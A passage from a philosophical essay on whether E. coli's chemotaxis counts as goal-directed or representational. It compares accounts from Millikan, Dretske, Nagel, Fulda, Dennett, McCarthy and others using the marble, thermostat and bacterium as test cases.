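Sloman did not assess this mechanism himself, so these conclusions about *E. coli* are inferences from his general definitions. The bacterium certainly has needs in his sense, since it must take in food to survive. The receptors, CheA and CheY have functions because they help meet that need. By his test for mediated control, though, the aim of reaching food is a direct control state, since it lies in how the parts are connected and nobody could remove it and leave them working.

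The cell may still have a desire-like state in the sense used in Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz's 2003 chapter, because CheY carrying phosphate has the function of making the motors change direction. The signal from a heart's pacemaker cells is desire-like in the same sense, so this state is no more evidence of a goal in the bacterium than that signal is in the heart.

At least in this pathway, the cell has no sensor for its own needs. Its serine receptors detect serine, and would work the same way if the cell were full. Adler's mutants swam to a sugar that was no use to them. In this respect *E. coli* is simpler than the creatures Scheutz and Sloman simulated, whose "hunger" depended on how much energy they had left.

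Berg jokingly suggests calling the internal signal that sets the chance of a tumble "happiness", but the signal comes surprisingly close to fitting the 2003 chapter's definition of a positive affective state. Low CheA activity keeps the cell running, and running up a gradient keeps the activity low, so the state tends to prolong itself. Adaptation meanwhile tends to end the state by pushing the activity back up. Neither process involves a stored description of the state.

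In Macnab and Koshland's experiment, cells lost about three-quarters of their serine, and 12 seconds later observers could not tell them from cells that had lost none. If the cells had kept a goal of getting back to the serine, one might expect some trace of it in their behaviour. The behaviour alone isn't conclusive, because there may be no better way to search an evenly mixed liquid than to swim about at random, which the cells were doing anyway. The mechanism gives stronger evidence against a lasting goal. It has nowhere to keep one, because the record of the higher concentration disappears as methylation adjusts to the lower one.

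### Signals that describe and direct at once

It may be a mistake to look for separate goals and beliefs in a bacterium. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both describe how things are and direct what to do. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call's function is to bring them to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. The call can only serve that function properly if there is food there, so it also describes where food is.

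Millikan considers a pushmi-pullyu representation more primitive than either a description or a command, rather than a combination of the two. A pure description, such as the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, is useless until it is combined with a desire, such as the desire to stay dry, and that takes some capacity for practical inference. The chick needs no such capacity if the hen's call directly causes it to move to where she has found food.

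The signal from CheA to the motors fits this description very well. A drop in the amount of CheY carrying phosphate normally results from a rise in the concentration of attractant, and it keeps the cell running. One could translate the drop as both "things have been getting better" and "carry on", and no inference is needed to get from the first to the second. The signal presumably also has a function in Millikan's sense, since it seems safe to assume that bacteria with this link got more food than those without it.

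Does the signal represent reaching food as a goal? On Millikan's definition, a directive representation has the function of guiding its user to produce the state that would satisfy it. CheY guides a motor to keep turning counterclockwise. The hen's call varies with the location of the food, which gives some reason to say that it directs the chick there, but nothing in *E. coli* varies with where the food is. Its signal is the same whether the cell is running north or south towards serine, and in Berg and Brown's experiment with glutamate it was the same for cells running in every direction.

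A defender of the richer reading could answer that the signal's function extends beyond the motor. The motor's turning normally takes the cell to a better place to feed, which is why natural selection kept the signal. This is true, but the same is true of every step between the receptor and the digested meal, so the defender would have to show what makes one of those effects the content of the command. Even on the richer reading, the signal isn't a goal in the strict sense, because it lasts only while conditions are changing and the cell can't hold it back, save it for later or separate it from the movement it produces.

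### Magnetic bacteria

The problem of which effect to choose has a well-known counterpart for descriptive representations. Some bacteria that live in water and can't tolerate much oxygen contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it reaches deeper water, which has less oxygen. The philosopher Fred Dretske made these bacteria famous in *Misrepresentation* (1986). A bar magnet held nearby may lead them up into oxygen-rich water that kills them.

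Dretske saw that whether the magnet makes the magnetosomes misrepresent anything depends on what they are supposed to indicate. They are wrong if they are supposed to indicate the direction of oxygen-poor water, but right if they are supposed to indicate only the direction of the magnetic field around them, even though that field no longer leads to such water. The magnetosomes usually help the bacteria because they align with the field and the field leads to oxygen-poor water, so simply appealing to what they are for does not decide between the two readings.

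Millikan determines what magnetosomes represent by asking what the rest of the organism needs. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* summarise her answer as being that magnetosomes direct the bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north. The bacterium has no use for north as such, and its ancestors survived because they reached water with little oxygen. The notes also count the magnetosome as an early example of what Millikan later called a pushmi-pullyu representation.

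Chemotaxis raises the same question. A fall in CheA's activity might mean that more receptors have bound serine, that there has been more serine in the past second than in the three before it, or that food lies ahead. In the glutamate experiment, the first two were true (with glutamate in place of serine), but the third was false for most cells because no direction was better than any other. Whether the experimenters made the cells misrepresent anything depends on which of these the signal means. Millikan's approach favours a reading about food, though the mechanism would be the same on all three readings.

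In one respect, *E. coli* makes a better case for representation than magnetic bacteria do. Bechtel's account of the steam governor required a user for which one thing stands in for another. It is hard to find such a user in magnetic bacteria, because a magnetosome turns the cell directly, as a compass needle would turn a light boat it was glued to. In *E. coli*, surface receptors affect a messenger, and separate motors respond to that messenger. The concentration of serine can't turn a motor by itself, so the messenger stands in for it.

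### Are simple detectors representations?

Many philosophers would say that there is no need to talk of meaning here, because the states involved are just detectors, which a particular stimulus sets off and which produce a particular effect. Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many detectors are representations in the full sense. His examples include magnetosomes, the hairs that close a Venus flytrap, and a nerve cell in crickets that responds to the ultrasound of bats and makes the cricket steer away. Even philosophers whose theories count such things as representations tend to be embarrassed by this. Millikan, for example, has called them representations in the way that zero is a number. Artiga sees no reason for embarrassment, and had already defended a similar view in *Liberal Representationalism*.

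He proposes three marks of a genuine representation: mentioning it helps to explain behaviour, attributing content to it guides research, and it can be false. The chemotaxis signal meets the last two fairly well. Adler began by asking whether the bacteria were detecting the attractants themselves or the energy they got from them, and Macnab and Koshland made progress by asking what the cells were comparing. If the signal's content is that the cell is heading towards food, the signal would be false in Berg and Brown's glutamate case.

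Explanation is the difficult one, because a biochemist can follow the process from serine to receptor to CheA to CheY to motor without mentioning what any of it means. Artiga replies with Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause explains why something happens when it does, as the arrival of serine explains why a run lasted longer just now. A structuring cause explains why the system is wired so that one thing leads to the other. A drop in CheA's activity lengthens runs rather than shortening them, presumably because such a drop usually meant that conditions were improving for the cell's ancestors, so what the signal indicated helps to explain the wiring.

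Dretske himself did not extend this to innate detectors. He thought that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why an individual has it, just as Clyde's preference for redheads doesn't explain why his girlfriend Doris has red hair. On his view, only learning can make a state's content a cause of what an individual does. Artiga answers that most philosophers now reject the claim about natural selection.

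Even if they are right to reject it, the argument has a gap. We can explain the wiring of *E. coli* historically by saying that low CheA activity *went along with* improving conditions, and it isn't clear what we add by saying that it *represented* them. Schulte, one of the critics Artiga had in mind, makes a related complaint in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*. Artiga attacks the argument that the physical explanation leaves no room for content, but Schulte regards a different explanatory challenge as the real one and holds that nothing in Artiga's defence meets it.

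Who wins this debate may not matter for the question about goals, though. Artiga's crickets and flytraps mainly detect that something is the case. Even if a bacterium represents a rise in serine, that representation is closer to a belief than a goal, because it represents what is the case rather than what is to be brought about.

Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have concentrated on this descriptive kind of representation and neglected others that neuroscientists regularly attribute to the brain, such as motor commands and error signals. The complaint is fair, and it suggests a more promising way to argue for something goal-like in *E. coli*, since CheY acts on the motors much as a motor command does. But a motor command need not specify the purpose of the movement, just as an order to a ship's engine room to keep going ahead doesn't have to include the destination.

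### Three stricter conditions

Other philosophers have set conditions for representation that would rule out bacteria altogether. Jerry Fodor did so in a 1986 paper called *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. A paramecium is a single-celled organism, larger than a bacterium, that responds to things like light. Fodor thought that it responds only to properties that figure in laws of nature. People can also respond to properties that don't, such as a shirt's being crumpled, and Fodor held that only an organism with mental representations could do this.

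*E. coli* clearly fails this condition. Its receptors bind serine because of the molecule's shape and charge, and a physicist could put even the change in concentration over four seconds into an equation. But the condition looks too demanding as a test for goals. Temperature also appears in laws of nature, yet the heater that stores "19°C by six" has a goal in the strict sense. Unlike the bacterium, the heater has a separate item that stands for its target, and it doesn't matter that physics can describe that target.

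Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), requires a perceptual state to be accurate or inaccurate, and that being accurate is not the same as helping the organism survive. On these grounds Burge thinks perception may extend as far as spiders and their relatives, but that simpler organisms only register stimulation. He looks for perceptual constancies, such as the capacity to see a plate as round both from above and from the side.

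Exact adaptation is the opposite of a constancy, though it can look like one because the cell's signal stays the same at very different concentrations. Someone who sees the plate as round keeps track of its shape while the light reaching their eyes varies, whereas a cell that has adapted has stopped signalling the concentration to its motors. Burge's point about accuracy also applies here. The only reason to call the cells in the glutamate experiment mistaken was that their longer runs weren't getting them to food, and failing to benefit is not obviously an error. Still, his condition is about perceiving the world, and it would take a further argument to show that only things that perceive can have goals.

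Fred Adams (2018) sets the strictest requirement. According to Sims, Adams holds that behaviour is cognitive only if it comes from states with conceptual content, of the kind that beliefs have, and that bacteria merely have hardwired responses to sensory information. "Hardwired" describes the pathway from receptor to motor well, but the requirement for conceptual content is harder to defend. Sims objects that cognitive scientists study a great deal that doesn't involve concepts, and proposes that representation comes in degrees, according to how far into the future a state's content reaches. The lowest degree covers states directed at conditions that the organism hasn't yet met and must seek or avoid to stay alive.

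Chemotaxis probably doesn't place *E. coli* even at the bottom of this scale. The cell's record covers only the past four seconds. To anticipate, the cell would need some state that represents the next few seconds, and its known states are explained by the last few. Longer runs make sense only if a direction that has been improving will probably keep improving, but the cell can benefit from that pattern without anticipating it, just as an umbrella is useful where it rains without anticipating rain.

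### Starting with simple organisms

People may have set conditions like these just because they started by thinking about humans. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, make this charge against much of cognitive science. A biologist stains a sample to make certain structures stand out, and may come to think that the stained structures are the ones that matter. Because the Gram stain colours some bacteria violet and not others, bacteriologists came to believe in a deep natural division that has turned out to be much less important. Lyon and Keijzer argue that using human thought as the standard similarly draws attention to whatever resembles it and away from everything else.

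They recommend starting instead from what cognition does for living things, and point out that biologists in other fields learned about human bodies by studying yeast, flies and bacteria. They also warn against treating simple behaviour as obviously mechanical. Philosophers often cite the *Sphex* wasp, which is supposed to repeat the same routine endlessly if someone interferes with it, but later experiments found its behaviour more complicated.

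The history of chemotaxis research gives some support to Lyon and Keijzer's proposal to begin with simple organisms. Few people who began with human memory would have looked for anything like it in a cell without nerves, but bacteria have something like it, and biochemists understand it better than they understand human memory. Lyon and Keijzer stress that they are choosing where to begin, not claiming what will be found. Someone who uses their method and begins with *E. coli* finds sensing, a short record of the past and action that depends on both, but no stored target. This suggests that goals in the strict sense came later.

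Researchers have not agreed on terms for this in recent work. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) contrasts the traditional view, that cognition typically involves forming and manipulating representations, with research on "minimal" or "basal" cognition, in which researchers look for cognitive capacities in slime moulds, plants and bacteria. In *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025) discuss the dispute over whether single bacteria make decisions. Critics of the idea that cells are conscious say that single bacteria don't.

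At least in chemotaxis, "decision" is too strong a word for what a bacterium does. At each moment a running cell has some chance of tumbling, and what it has recently sensed raises or lowers that chance. The cell never compares what running and tumbling would each lead to. A biologist can still say that it swims *in order to* reach food, and the philosopher Fermín Fulda holds that a bacterium can pursue a goal without representing one.

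## Can an organism have goals without representing them?

If Fulda is right, something other than a representation must make it true that a bacterium is pursuing food. It is hard to say what that could be, since a marble in a bowl always ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone thinks it is pursuing the bottom. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have tied goals to how a system behaves, how it keeps itself alive, how its parts affect one another, or how observers explain it. All these accounts use "goal" more broadly than the strict sense, which requires an enduring representation.

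### Feedback and persistence

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to define purpose without referring to a system's internal workings. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, where the remaining gap between the system and its goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo homing in on a ship and a person lifting a glass of water both use this kind of feedback. A patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose feedback is faulty, swings the glass back and forth more and more widely until the water spills.

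A thermostat easily fits the feedback account, in which goal-directed behavior is guided by signals about the distance from the goal. *E. coli* fits less well, because its motors respond to whether the concentration of an attractant has been rising, and nothing in the cell registers how far away the food is. A marble in a rounded bowl is also a difficult case, because gravity pushes it back harder the further it is from the bottom, which looks like a response to that distance. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could reply that the marble receives no signal.

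The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble more systematically in 1977. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes his two main marks of a goal-directed system. Such a system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. For example, the human body keeps the blood at about 90% water whether a person has just run a race or drunk a litre of tea. Nagel wanted his definition to also cover a tadpole growing into a frog, so he did not define goals in terms of wanting or intending.

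The marble seems to have both marks, so Nagel added a third condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the thing that gets disturbed and the thing that corrects it must be able to vary independently. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its heater, the room can be cold while the heater stays off. If biologists remove the protein that carries the signal to the motors in *E. coli*, the concentration can change without affecting the swimming. But moving a marble up the side of a bowl always changes the force on it, so on this reading the marble fails the third condition, while the thermostat and the bacterium meet it.

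Nagel's conditions are less useful for identifying *which* end a system is directed to. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light could show that they move to keep the light around them constant. Wright thought the function of this movement was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. On a purely behavioural account, the goal has to be constant light, since that is what the plankton's movements maintain. By the same reasoning, *E. coli* is directed to serine or galactose and not to nourishment, because Adler's mutants swam to a sugar they couldn't digest.

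### When there is nothing to find

Defining a goal as a relation to some object is a problem when the object does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mouse hole. The cat can't be approaching a definite relation to a mouse that does not exist. Okasha gives the similar case of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up.

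We can't tell what the salmon's goal is just from knowing that it would reach the stream if the stream were still flowing. Salmon find their streams largely by smell, so it might also reach a drainpipe that gave off the same smell. Its goal could still be the stream, the smell or a place to spawn. Okasha grants that considering hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to look directly at what is going on inside the animal.

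A representation can stand for something that does not exist. Someone who goes out to buy bread from a shop that closed last week still has the goal of buying bread there. But a philosopher who says that the salmon represents its goal must still explain why the representation stands for the stream rather than the smell, just as Dretske and Millikan had to explain what magnetosomes indicate.

Missing objects are less of a problem for behavioural accounts of bacteria. *E. coli* runs and tumbles in its usual way both in liquid with plenty of evenly mixed serine and in liquid with none. Nothing in the cell marks the difference between looking for absent food and not looking for food at all. A defender of Nagel can therefore say that the cell has a tendency to climb gradients even when there is no gradient, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. This explanation fits the cat less well,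 because the cat crouches at a particular hole and not in the middle of the lawn.

### Responding to what a situation offers

In *Natural Agency* (2017), Fulda says he thinks both sides of the debate over bacterial cognition wrongly assume that a system can't be an agent without cognition. Many people who attribute cognition to bacteria argue that only cognition could explain why their behaviour is flexible and suits their circumstances, while many who deny it conclude that bacteria are merely mechanisms.

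Fulda's alternative relies on affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what an environment offers a particular animal. A thin branch affords a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow. He defines an agent as a system that can respond in a range of ways to its conditions, treating them as helping or hindering its goals. On this view, to explain what an agent does, we need to know its goal, what it can do and what its situation offers, but we don't need to find a representation inside it.

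*E. coli* has a larger range of responses than its swimming suggests. In a broth containing both glucose and lactose, it uses up the glucose first, nearly stops growing while it makes the enzymes it needs to digest lactose, and then grows again. It is natural to describe this as making use of what the broth offers. A marble at a given point on the side of a bowl can only roll one way, so it has no range of responses. A thermostat is harder to classify because it has two responses and uses whichever suits the temperature. Fulda could say that the goal belongs to the people in the house, but the definition of an agent doesn't include a test for whether a goal is a system's own.

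It also matters what it means to respond to something *as* an affordance. Galactose is food for a normal cell and useless to one of Adler's mutants, yet both swim towards it using the same receptors. If the normal cell responds to galactose as food, that must be because of what it can do with the sugar afterwards, or because of the history of its species, since the swimming response is the same in both cells. These are good reasons to say that finding food is a *function* of the response. Whether it is also the cell's goal depends on what a goal is, and Fulda's definition of an agent already uses the word "goal". He follows the philosopher Denis Walsh in treating goal-directedness as an observable feature of how a whole system behaves, so his account has the same difficulties as Nagel's in identifying goals.

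### Keeping oneself going

Some researchers think a bacterium's goals are its own because it will eventually die if it can't find food, whereas a thermostat comes to no harm if the room stays cold. López-Díaz and Gershenson's *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines a system as autonomous if it makes and replaces the parts that keep its own processes running. A cell, for example, builds the enzymes that carry out its chemistry, and that chemistry supplies the material for more enzymes. The paper counts an autonomous system as goal-directed if it tends to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to keep going. It explicitly excludes systems that just settle into equilibrium, which rules out the marble, and systems whose targets come from outside, which rules out the thermostat.

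Their single-celled example is the slime mould *Physarum* rather than *E. coli*, but they propose measures that could also apply to *E. coli*. One measure considers the machinery that links a system's sensing to its actions and estimates how much of it the system makes itself, giving more weight to the parts that matter most for its survival. A thermostat would score 0 because its sensor and switch come from a factory. *E. coli* should score close to 1 because it makes its own receptors, messenger proteins and motors.

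López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish goal-directedness from agency, which they say requires anticipation. They measure anticipation by how much knowing a system's internal state reduces the error in predicting its next action, when the prediction already uses its surroundings, present sensing, condition and history. *E. coli* would probably score low, because its relevant internal state is the methylation of its receptors, which would add little to a prediction that already used the cell's history.

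Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also ground goals in self-maintenance, but for them an animal's network of habits is what must maintain itself. They picture a goal as a temporary attractor, which loses its pull once the animal reaches it. They count an attractor as a goal only if it has a place in a larger structure of means and ends that helps to keep the animal's way of life going. Without this condition, every end state would be a goal, so the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die, and nothing could ever fail to reach its goal.

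They set three requirements. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it. The system must be able to adjust to disturbances and switch to another method if something blocks its way. Finally, success and failure must have suitable consequences, so repeating the same action regardless of the result does not count. A guest who wants ginger ale and finds none in the fridge might try the pantry, then a shop, then a café, or give up and drink something else.

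A thermostat connected to a broken heater keeps signaling for heat indefinitely, so it fails the third requirement. The marble fails all three. *E. coli* adjusts to changes in concentration, but when a search for food fails, it keeps running and tumbling instead of switching to a new approach. Barandiaran and Rama designed the requirements for animals with nervous systems and do not test them on bacteria, so this result probably wouldn't trouble them.

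Barandiaran and Rama also have an answer to the problem of the missing goal object. A migrating bird may fly towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and they say the place can still act as an attractor because it still organises the bird's flight. The flight is indeed organised around the place, but something in the bird must be doing the organising, since the place may be a thousand kilometres away. Barandiaran and Rama leave open whether that something represents the place. They say that the whole course of an action, including its possible failure, must be implied at each moment, and that a behaviourist might call this a disposition and a cognitive scientist a representation.

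Salmon present a more basic problem for tying goals to survival. Many Pacific salmon swim hundreds of kilometres upriver, spawn and die within weeks. Their journey seems clearly directed to an end, but it contributes to their death. López-Díaz and Gershenson could say that it maintains the lineage, but the individual fish senses the river and swims. Barandiaran and Rama could say that it maintains the salmon's way of behaving, but that ends when the fish dies. Self-maintenance seems to explain needs better than goals. It explains why food matters to a bacterium, but not what makes the bacterium's behaviour directed to food.

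### Two networks that do the same thing

Something can have goals of its own only if it is a single system. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) looked at this condition using simulated creatures that evolved to play a simple game. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and a creature scored by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Its "brain" was a network of two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. Fifty populations started with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen reached a perfect score.

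In one of the perfect networks, signals ran only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In another, two hidden elements also affected each other. Albantakis compared them using integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much of a system's information about its own causes and effects would be lost if the system were divided at its weakest point. In the forward-only network, Φ is zero because some part is always unaffected by the others. In the other network, the two linked elements have a Φ above zero and form what Albantakis calls a causally autonomous entity. The forward-only network contains no such entity, although it plays just as well.

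Six of the thirteen populations that played the simple game perfectly had evolved feedback connections, so the connections gave no obvious advantage in that game. In a harder version, where the creatures had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, evolution produced more integrated networks. Albantakis suggests that such networks can do more with fewer elements.

Albantakis also considered whether the creatures represented their surroundings, using the measure

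R = H(E : M | S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the internal network, and S is the state of the sensors. R measures how much information M carries about E beyond what S already carries. A camera scores zero because it only copies what reaches it. Even larger creatures, with ten hidden elements, scored only about 0.6 bits in a similar game. But a high score would not have shown that a creature had a goal, because R measures information about how things are, and an observer can find such information in a network that makes no use of it.

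The marble has no parts that affect one another in a relevant way. In a simple thermostat, the sensor affects the switch and the switch affects the heater, but the heater affects the sensor only by warming the room, so the device itself works like the forward-only network. *E. coli* does have an internal loop, between its kinase and the methyl groups, but that loop only resets the cell's sensitivity. Albantakis thinks that even the integrated creatures are a long way from having goals of their own. If we already have reason to think there is a goal, causal unity might help to settle *whose* it is.

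### Beliefs and goals as useful descriptions

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a fact about the system that makes it have a goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to a thermostat, although it can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. Its goal is that the room should be all right.

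McCarthy thought such descriptions were most useful for systems whose structure we hardly know, and unnecessary for a thermostat, whose workings are simple. Even when a programmer has the complete text of a program, its current state may be hard to observe, and simulating it might take a billion times too long. It may be quicker to work out that the program has a false belief and then look for the cause.

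One of McCarthy's ideas separates the thermostat from the bacterium. He wanted to call a machine's action deliberate if the machine would have acted differently had its intentions been different. This requires a theory in which the intention is one component that we can change while holding the others fixed. That is easy for a thermostat with a dial. If the heater is off in a room at 21°C, we know it would be on if the dial were set to 23°C. It is much less clear what *E. coli* would do if it had a different goal, because no single component of the cell corresponds to the goal. We would have to imagine different receptors, or different wiring between the receptors and the motors. The test is close to Sloman's test for a mediated control state, although McCarthy thought that such neat components usually exist only in our approximate theories.

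We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from what its parts are designed to do. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour and shows us something we would otherwise miss. He sees no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one did.

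We can use physics to predict that a marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl and how long it will take, so we learn nothing more by saying that the marble wants to be at the bottom and believes that the bottom is downhill. The stance is a little more useful for the thermostat, since someone who has never opened one can use it to predict that the thermostat will turn on the heater in a cold room. For *E. coli*, it correctly predicts that the cells will gather where there is food. But it makes the wrong prediction about Adler's mutants, which swim towards galactose even though a rational food-seeker in their place would have no reason to. It also gives us no reason to expect the result of Berg and Brown's experiment, in which cells made longer runs in every direction when an attractant increased everywhere at once. Someone who knows how the cell is built can predict both results.

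In animal behaviour, too, settling for an explanation in terms of planning can mean missing a simpler one. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. They seem to study the ground and plan a route before they set off, but according to the experiments Okasha cites, they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

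In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett analysed goals in terms of what a system registers, where registering is a simpler relative of believing. A system has the goal G if it tends to do whatever it registers as a way of getting G. Bennett added that we should explain behaviour by goals only if doing so brings together cases that no single mechanism explains. Whenever a thermostat turns on the heating, the same strip bends and closes the same switch, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. The same seems to be true of chemotaxis, since one pathway accounts for all of it. But a dog that wants to get out may scratch at the door, bark or fetch its lead, and these movements have little in common except their purpose.

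Sloman argues against Dennett that we don't need to assume rationality. It is enough to know a system's design, including the information it stores and uses as well as its physical parts. Suppose the heater that stores "19°C by six" has a programming error that makes it start warming the house at midnight. It plans badly, so treating it as rational would mislead us. An engineer can still find the stored target, see that the program uses it as a target, and locate the mistake.

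Dennett could answer that the engineer is relying on rationality without noticing, because to decide that the number is a target, she has to assume that the program makes some sort of sense. But she only has to assume that its parts have functions, which is a much weaker assumption than rationality, since a part can have a function in a system that uses it badly. Sloman's approach also explains why the intentional stance works when it does. Many systems contain states that guide them well enough for us to ignore how the states do it.

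### Do we project goals onto organisms?

Okasha raises the possibility that people project goal-directedness onto nature, and that the processes we call goal-directed may have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they could recognise such processes, and argued only about what these had in common. Okasha gives three reasons for doubt. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed". The processes usually listed as goal-directed are very different, and knowing how a salmon finds its stream does not help to explain how a salamander regrows a leg. Psychologists have also found that people readily see purposes where there are none.

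Okasha thinks goal-directedness is real only if the processes called goal-directed share some internal feature. Mayr had proposed that a genetic program guides each of them. Okasha rejects this because genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed set of instructions. Okasha thinks the best remaining candidate is an inner representation of the end state, not necessarily conscious, that helps to bring that state about. But Okasha doubts that all of the processes involve such a representation, giving a tadpole's growth into a frog as an example.

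This brings Okasha close to the strict sense of "goal", but the argument moves rather quickly from the variety of goal-directed systems to the conclusion that we project goals onto them. Predators are varied too, and knowing how a web traps flies does not help explain how wolves run down an elk, but there is still an objective fact about which animals are predators. It can also be a fact that a system reaches the same end by different routes and corrects for disturbances, even if systems do this in many unrelated ways. Even if Nagel's class is too mixed to be of much scientific use, it need not be a product of our imagination.

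Okasha is more positive about treating whole organisms *as if* they had the goal of surviving and reproducing. An evolutionary biologist may say that worker bees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive, without meaning that bees want anything. This shorthand is useful as long as an organism's traits all tend to serve the same end, and it fails when they don't. For example, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke complete its life cycle but doesn't help the ant.

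AI researchers have met some of the same difficulties in measuring goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise a measure based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises some quantity. If a simulated mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a mouse wants cheese in general, this particular piece or an end to its hunger. Examining a system's internal workings is difficult too, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different means. When Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, another program did no better than chance at identifying from a network's weights which task it had learned.

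They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. The experiment offers limited support for this. The networks were sorting points into two groups, which is hardly pursuing a goal, and a program's failure to find a pattern in raw weights does not show that there is none. An engineer who knows the computing heater's design can find the target in a few minutes.

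### Facts and words

Most of the accounts agree about the marble but not about the other two cases. The table shows what each account seems to imply, including for cases its supporters have not discussed.

| Account | Marble | Thermostat with a dial | *E. coli* swimming to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel: persistence and flexibility | No goal | Goal | Goal |
| Fulda: responding to affordances | No goal | Unclear | Goal |
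| López-Díaz and Gershenson: self-maintenance | No goal | Goal only from outside | Probably a goal |
| Barandiaran and Rama: a network of habits | No goal | Goal only from outside | Probably no goal |
| Bennett: no single mechanism | No goal | No goal | Probably no goal |
| Strict sense: an enduring representation | No goal | Borderline | No goal |

Fulda and Sloman need not disagree about the facts of *E. coli*'s behaviour or expect different results from any experiment on it. Both can accept the same account of its receptors and motors, and agree that swimming to food serves its needs and that it has no stored target. Here they disagree mostly about whether to call the cell's behaviour the pursuit of a goal.

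The choice of the word "goal" still matters because people draw inferences from it. If we say that a person has the goal of reaching food, we expect them to be able to put it off, to remember it when no food is in sight and to look for another way when the first one fails. None of this follows from having a goal in Nagel's sense, and *E. coli* does none of it in its chemotaxis. Anyone who uses the wider sense has to avoid applying these expectations to every organism it covers.

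Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out whether plankton are following light or oxygen by changing one and not the other, and whether a *Portia* spider plans its route by changing the lines it can see. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a human case that psychologists have argued over for decades. An infant of about ten months watches an adult hide a toy at A several times and finds it there each time. The adult then hides it at B in full view, but after a delay of a few seconds, the infant often still reaches for A. Jean Piaget attributed the mistake to how infants represent objects. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith attributed it to a practised movement overriding a fading memory of where the toy went.

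These explanations lead to different predictions. If the habit of reaching causes the mistake, more practice at A should make it more common, and a change of posture should make it less common. Experiments have found both, and infants who stand up for the search at B do better than those who stay sitting. Infants also rarely make the mistake when they only have to look at the right place. These results favour Thelen and Smith's explanation of why infants reach to A. But infants also look at the adults more often just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy and were not just repeating a movement.
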